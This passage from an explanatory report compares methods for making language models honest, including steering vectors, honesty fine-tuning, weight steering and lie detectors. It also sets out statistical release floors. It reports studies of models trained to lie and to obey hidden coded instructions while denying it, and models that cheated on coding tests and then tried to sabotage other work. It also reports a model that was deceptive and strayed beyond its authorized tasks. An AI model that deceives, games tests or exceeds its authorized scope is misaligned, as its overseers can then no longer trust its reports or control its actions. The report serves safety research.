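6. **Report every property separately.** Give the direction of each change, and count refusals and invalid answers instead of leaving them out. For conditional steering, also report how often the program steered the wrong prompts.
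7. **Repeat the tests on the model that will be used.** Run them again after any change to its weights, its system prompt, the vector or the steering strength.

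## Combining the methods and deciding whether a model is good enough

A developer who has checked a steering vector for side effects still has to decide whether to use steering at all. A prompt or further training might work better, and two methods together might work better than either one alone. The developer then has to decide whether the resulting model is good enough to release.

### Which method worked best on models trained to lie?

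*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, compared methods on 32 models with different kinds of dishonesty, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly summary of research papers. This is the study by Rowan Wang and colleagues in which steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by only about 15%.

The best single method was honesty fine-tuning. The researchers gave a model prompts that encouraged deception and trained it to answer honestly, on topics unrelated to the tests. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning and prompting both did better than more complicated methods, which included steering vectors, fuzzing (adding random noise inside the model) and training a separate honest persona.

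This makes fine-tuning with an honesty prompt a sensible first choice, but it is weaker evidence of how well steering can work. Casademunt and colleagues report that the Anthropic team had found that a vector from a single pair of answers was effective, whereas Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios and got much larger gains. The 65% also can't be compared with the 81% that steering reached on MASK, because the tests and models differ.

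A more serious doubt is that honesty fine-tuning, like self-report fine-tuning, may have erased the lies that researchers trained into some of the test models. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* tested this by fine-tuning the Llama model that obeyed coded instructions and denied doing so on Anthropic's honesty data. After 4,000 examples, the model obeyed 12.5% of the instructions, down from 82%, and its admissions rose from under 1% to 90%.

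The percentages imply that the model confessed in about 21 of the 22 cases where it still obeyed the coded instruction. But it also confessed on 52% of the prompts that contained no coded instruction, which makes that result less impressive. The Anthropic comparison included models of this type but did not report how often they still obeyed after training. Some of the rise from 27% to 52% could therefore come from models that had lost the behavior they were supposed to admit.

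Other trained behaviors were also fragile. After 4,000 examples of ordinary chat, a model trained never to write the word "smile" wrote it on 175 of 200 prompts. A false belief about an Olympic gold medal lasted somewhat better, but chat data still cut it from 77% to 29%. As noted earlier, such models also may not believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues found only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the seven families they surveyed.

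### Recovering facts that a model has learned to suppress

Casademunt and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor political topics. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from a second model that lacked the censorship.

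| Method | Access needed | Result on the two Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a plain text that contrasts a censored AI with an unbiased one | Raw text input | Among the best |
| Show 16 earlier questions with true answers | Control of the conversation | Among the best |
| Fine-tune on general honesty examples | Weights | Helped both, and recovered the most facts from the smaller model |
| Write the opening words of the answer | Control of the answer | More true facts, but also more false ones from the smaller model |
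| Steer toward honesty | Activations | Less reliable |
| Write the start of the user's next message | Raw text input | Less honest than with no method |

The first two methods need no training, and they also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. All three had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty beforehand. The researchers did not try fine-tuning or steering on these models because of their size, so those methods may rank differently on them.

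The choice of questions also affected the ranking. The researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused. If they had favored the refused questions, they would have expected abliteration, which removes the direction associated with refusal from a model's weights, to work best. A developer should therefore check whether a model is refusing or giving false answers before choosing a remedy.

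Whether a model is good enough also depends on its purpose. An auditor can ask the same question ten times and piece together the facts. The smaller model revealed 73% of them this way after honesty fine-tuning, but a user normally sees only one answer. The plain-text method also suits products poorly, because its output often includes false statements as examples of what a censored model would write. An auditor can sort these from the rest, but a parent asking about antibiotics shouldn't have to. None of the methods removed every falsehood.

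### Building one method into another

The simplest combination in these studies was a prompt on top of fine-tuning. Other researchers have merged steering and training more closely.

**Representation tuning** trains a steering vector into the weights, so the model needs no steering when it runs. Ackerman used two losses at once. One rewards the model for producing the example answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the other rewards activations that point along the honesty vector. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged which of two answers was more honest. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

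Representation tuning had effects comparable to or stronger than steering on morally ambiguous questions and on prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, but the differences were not statistically significant on these small datasets. Agreement between the two judges ranged from fair to very good, with a kappa between 0.33 and 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests measured only honesty, not the tuning's effects on refusals, privacy or fairness.

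**Weight steering** uses two fine-tuning runs, one that encourages a behavior and one that encourages its opposite. If $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the resulting weights, the steered model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + k(\theta_+ - \theta_-),$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the original weights and $k$ sets the strength. Suppose the honest run raises a weight by 0.5 and the dishonest run raises it by 0.3. Much of that rise probably reflects something the datasets share, such as their format. The subtraction removes the shared part and leaves 0.2.

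*AI Safety at the Frontier* describes two tests of weight steering from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. In the first, weight steering raised the share of correct answers to questions with misleading hints from 66% to 76% without reducing ordinary accuracy, whereas activation steering of similar strength reduced it. In the second, training on mathematics had cut a model's safety score to about 30%, and weight steering restored it to about 90% while preserving the model's performance in mathematics. Neither test covered privacy, fairness or calibration.

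**Steering during training** aims to stop a bad trait from forming. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes vectors for traits such as sycophancy. A developer can measure how active a vector is to see whether a model is drifting toward the trait during training or a conversation. The developer can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the flattery found in the training data, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

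A prompt can work in a similar way. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a study by Anthropic and Redwood Research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive and tried to sabotage other work. Adding a line describing the cheating as acceptable to the training prompt cut this wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, but the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

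**Lie detectors** can help collect preference data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a detector to send suspicious answers to expensive, trusted reviewers and labeled the rest more cheaply. This makes raters less likely to miss an error and prefer the false answer. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion weights to 14% for one with 405 billion.

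The method was brittle when the data changed, which fits an earlier finding, cited by Anthropic, that detectors fail to generalize across types of lie. Detectors also make mistakes on individual statements. A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the comparison on 32 models, asking a model whether its own statement was true scored 0.82, and using an honesty-tuned model as the judge raised this to 0.88. A detector also has no statement to score when a model misleads by leaving something out.

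### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Properties improved | Known side effects | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty prompt | System prompt | Almost none | Honesty under pressure | Little studied | Moderate: gains on several models |
| General preference training | Weights | Many comparisons | Helpfulness, over-refusal | Sycophancy, privacy leaks, weaker refusal of disguised requests | Strong that effects depend on the data |
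| Separate rewards or limits | Weights | Labels or a grader for each property | Harm avoidance, more useful refusals | Vary with the balance chosen | Moderate: includes human comparisons |
| Calibration reward | Weights | Questions with checkable answers | Factual calibration | Slight loss of accuracy on the training task | Moderate: one small model, seven question sets |
| Metacognitive feedback | Weights | 32 answers per training question | Faithful calibration | Less gain in factual calibration on one model | Limited: two small models |
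| Self-report training | Weights | 770 conversations, or a judge for the reports | Admission of misconduct | False admissions, weaker obedience to system prompts | Limited: hard to separate from erased behavior |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Weights | A few thousand examples | Honesty | False admissions, erased test behavior | Moderate: best or near best in two comparisons |
| Activation steering | Activations | Tens to hundreds of prompts | Honesty under pressure | Lower general ability, changes in other properties | Mixed: depends on the vector and layer |
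| Weight steering | Weights | Two training runs | Sycophancy, refusal | Little studied | Limited: one study |

A company that only sends requests to someone else's model can use the first row and perhaps add example conversations. A developer with the model's weights can use every row, and the methods that need the fewest resources are worth trying first.

A side effect may also be hard to separate from the benefit. In the original version of self-report fine-tuning, the model admits to wrong answers that somebody else wrote. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* replaced these with the model's own wrong answers to remove an unwanted side effect. The change worked but made the training less effective, and the researchers found little conclusive evidence about why.

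No method in the table improves every trust property, so combining several will probably make a model better in some respects and worse in others.

### A floor for each property

An average is a bad way to judge such a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* gives a good example from Google's work on consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with or without irrelevant additions to the prompt. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 95% to about 75%:

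| | Before | After | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 32.2% | 97.1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Average | 63.6% | 86.1% | None |

With these illustrative floors, the model fails both times, first because it is unsafe and then because it refuses too much. The average rises by more than 22 points, so someone looking only at the average would think the work was nearly finished.

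A release rule can avoid this by setting a separate floor $f_k$ for each property $k$ and letting no surplus on one make up for a shortfall on another. Since test scores are estimates, the rule should use $L_k$, the lowest score that the results support with 95% confidence:

$$\text{release only if } L_k \ge f_k \text{ for every property } k.$$

The developer should set the floors before seeing any results, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that 75% is enough. Floors should be stricter for failures that would do more harm. For example, giving a parent the wrong dose for a four-year-old is much worse than refusing to explain why antibiotics don't work on flu. Some floors can be relative, such as "no more privacy leaks than the current model". A relative floor keeps a new release from being worse than the old one, but allows it to have the same faults.

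Floors are also useful earlier in development. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compared direct weight editing with steering on five small models. When tuning the methods, the researchers considered only settings that kept perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, below 1.15 times its normal level. Such a limit protects fluency but can miss other damage. Under steering, for example, Llama lost general knowledge while its answers stayed coherent.

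If a model falls below a required minimum, the developer can retrain it, restrict its use or abandon it. After any repair, the developer has to run all the tests again, including those the model had already passed.

### How many trials does a test need?

Suppose a model gives no dangerous dose in 300 test requests. If its true failure rate were $p$, it would get through all 300 with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. That probability drops to 5% at

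$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a model completes $n$ trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. At a million requests a day, even a 0.1% rate would mean up to 1,000 failures daily, so for the most serious harms a developer needs far larger tests or a second safeguard.

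Demanding a perfect record is hard on good models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is twice as good as a 1% limit requires, yet it would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. More trials allow a fairer rule:

| Rule | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that a model with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 trials | 5% | 22% |
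| At most 20 failures in 3,000 trials | 3% | 92% |

Both rules give about the same protection against the worse model, but the larger test rarely rejects the better one.

Having several floors creates more chances for an unlucky result. If each of five tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, and the tests are independent, at least one of them will fail it with probability

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

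The total error is lower if the tests tend to fail the same models. Cutting each test's error to 1% brings the total down to about 5%. The developer should do this by running more trials, not by lowering the floors.

The extra tests don't make it easier for a bad model to pass, because a model whose true privacy score is below the floor has at most a 5% chance of passing the privacy test, however well it does on the others. Retesting weakens the rule, because a model with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. A developer who keeps adjusting a model should therefore test it on fresh prompts each time.

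These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question about antibiotics amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. The calculations also don't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps searching for a request that works. In the study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, standard safety training made the models behave well on chat-like tests, but on agentic tasks they kept up to 70% of their earlier misalignment, which more chat prompts would not have revealed.

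### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

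A rule with floors would produce this decision, since nothing else the model did well made up for its alignment results. The decision also shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release over such results. But the reports don't reveal what the standards were, whether OpenAI had fixed them in advance or how close the model came to meeting them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a firm rule or made a judgment at the time. Nor can they predict what it would do with a model that came closer.

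GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it did release in November, would also fail some sets of floors. If the limits were, for example, 5% for cheating and 30% for guessing, the model would meet the cheating limit but fail on guessing, with a rate of 59%. None of the four models compared earlier on both measures would meet both limits.
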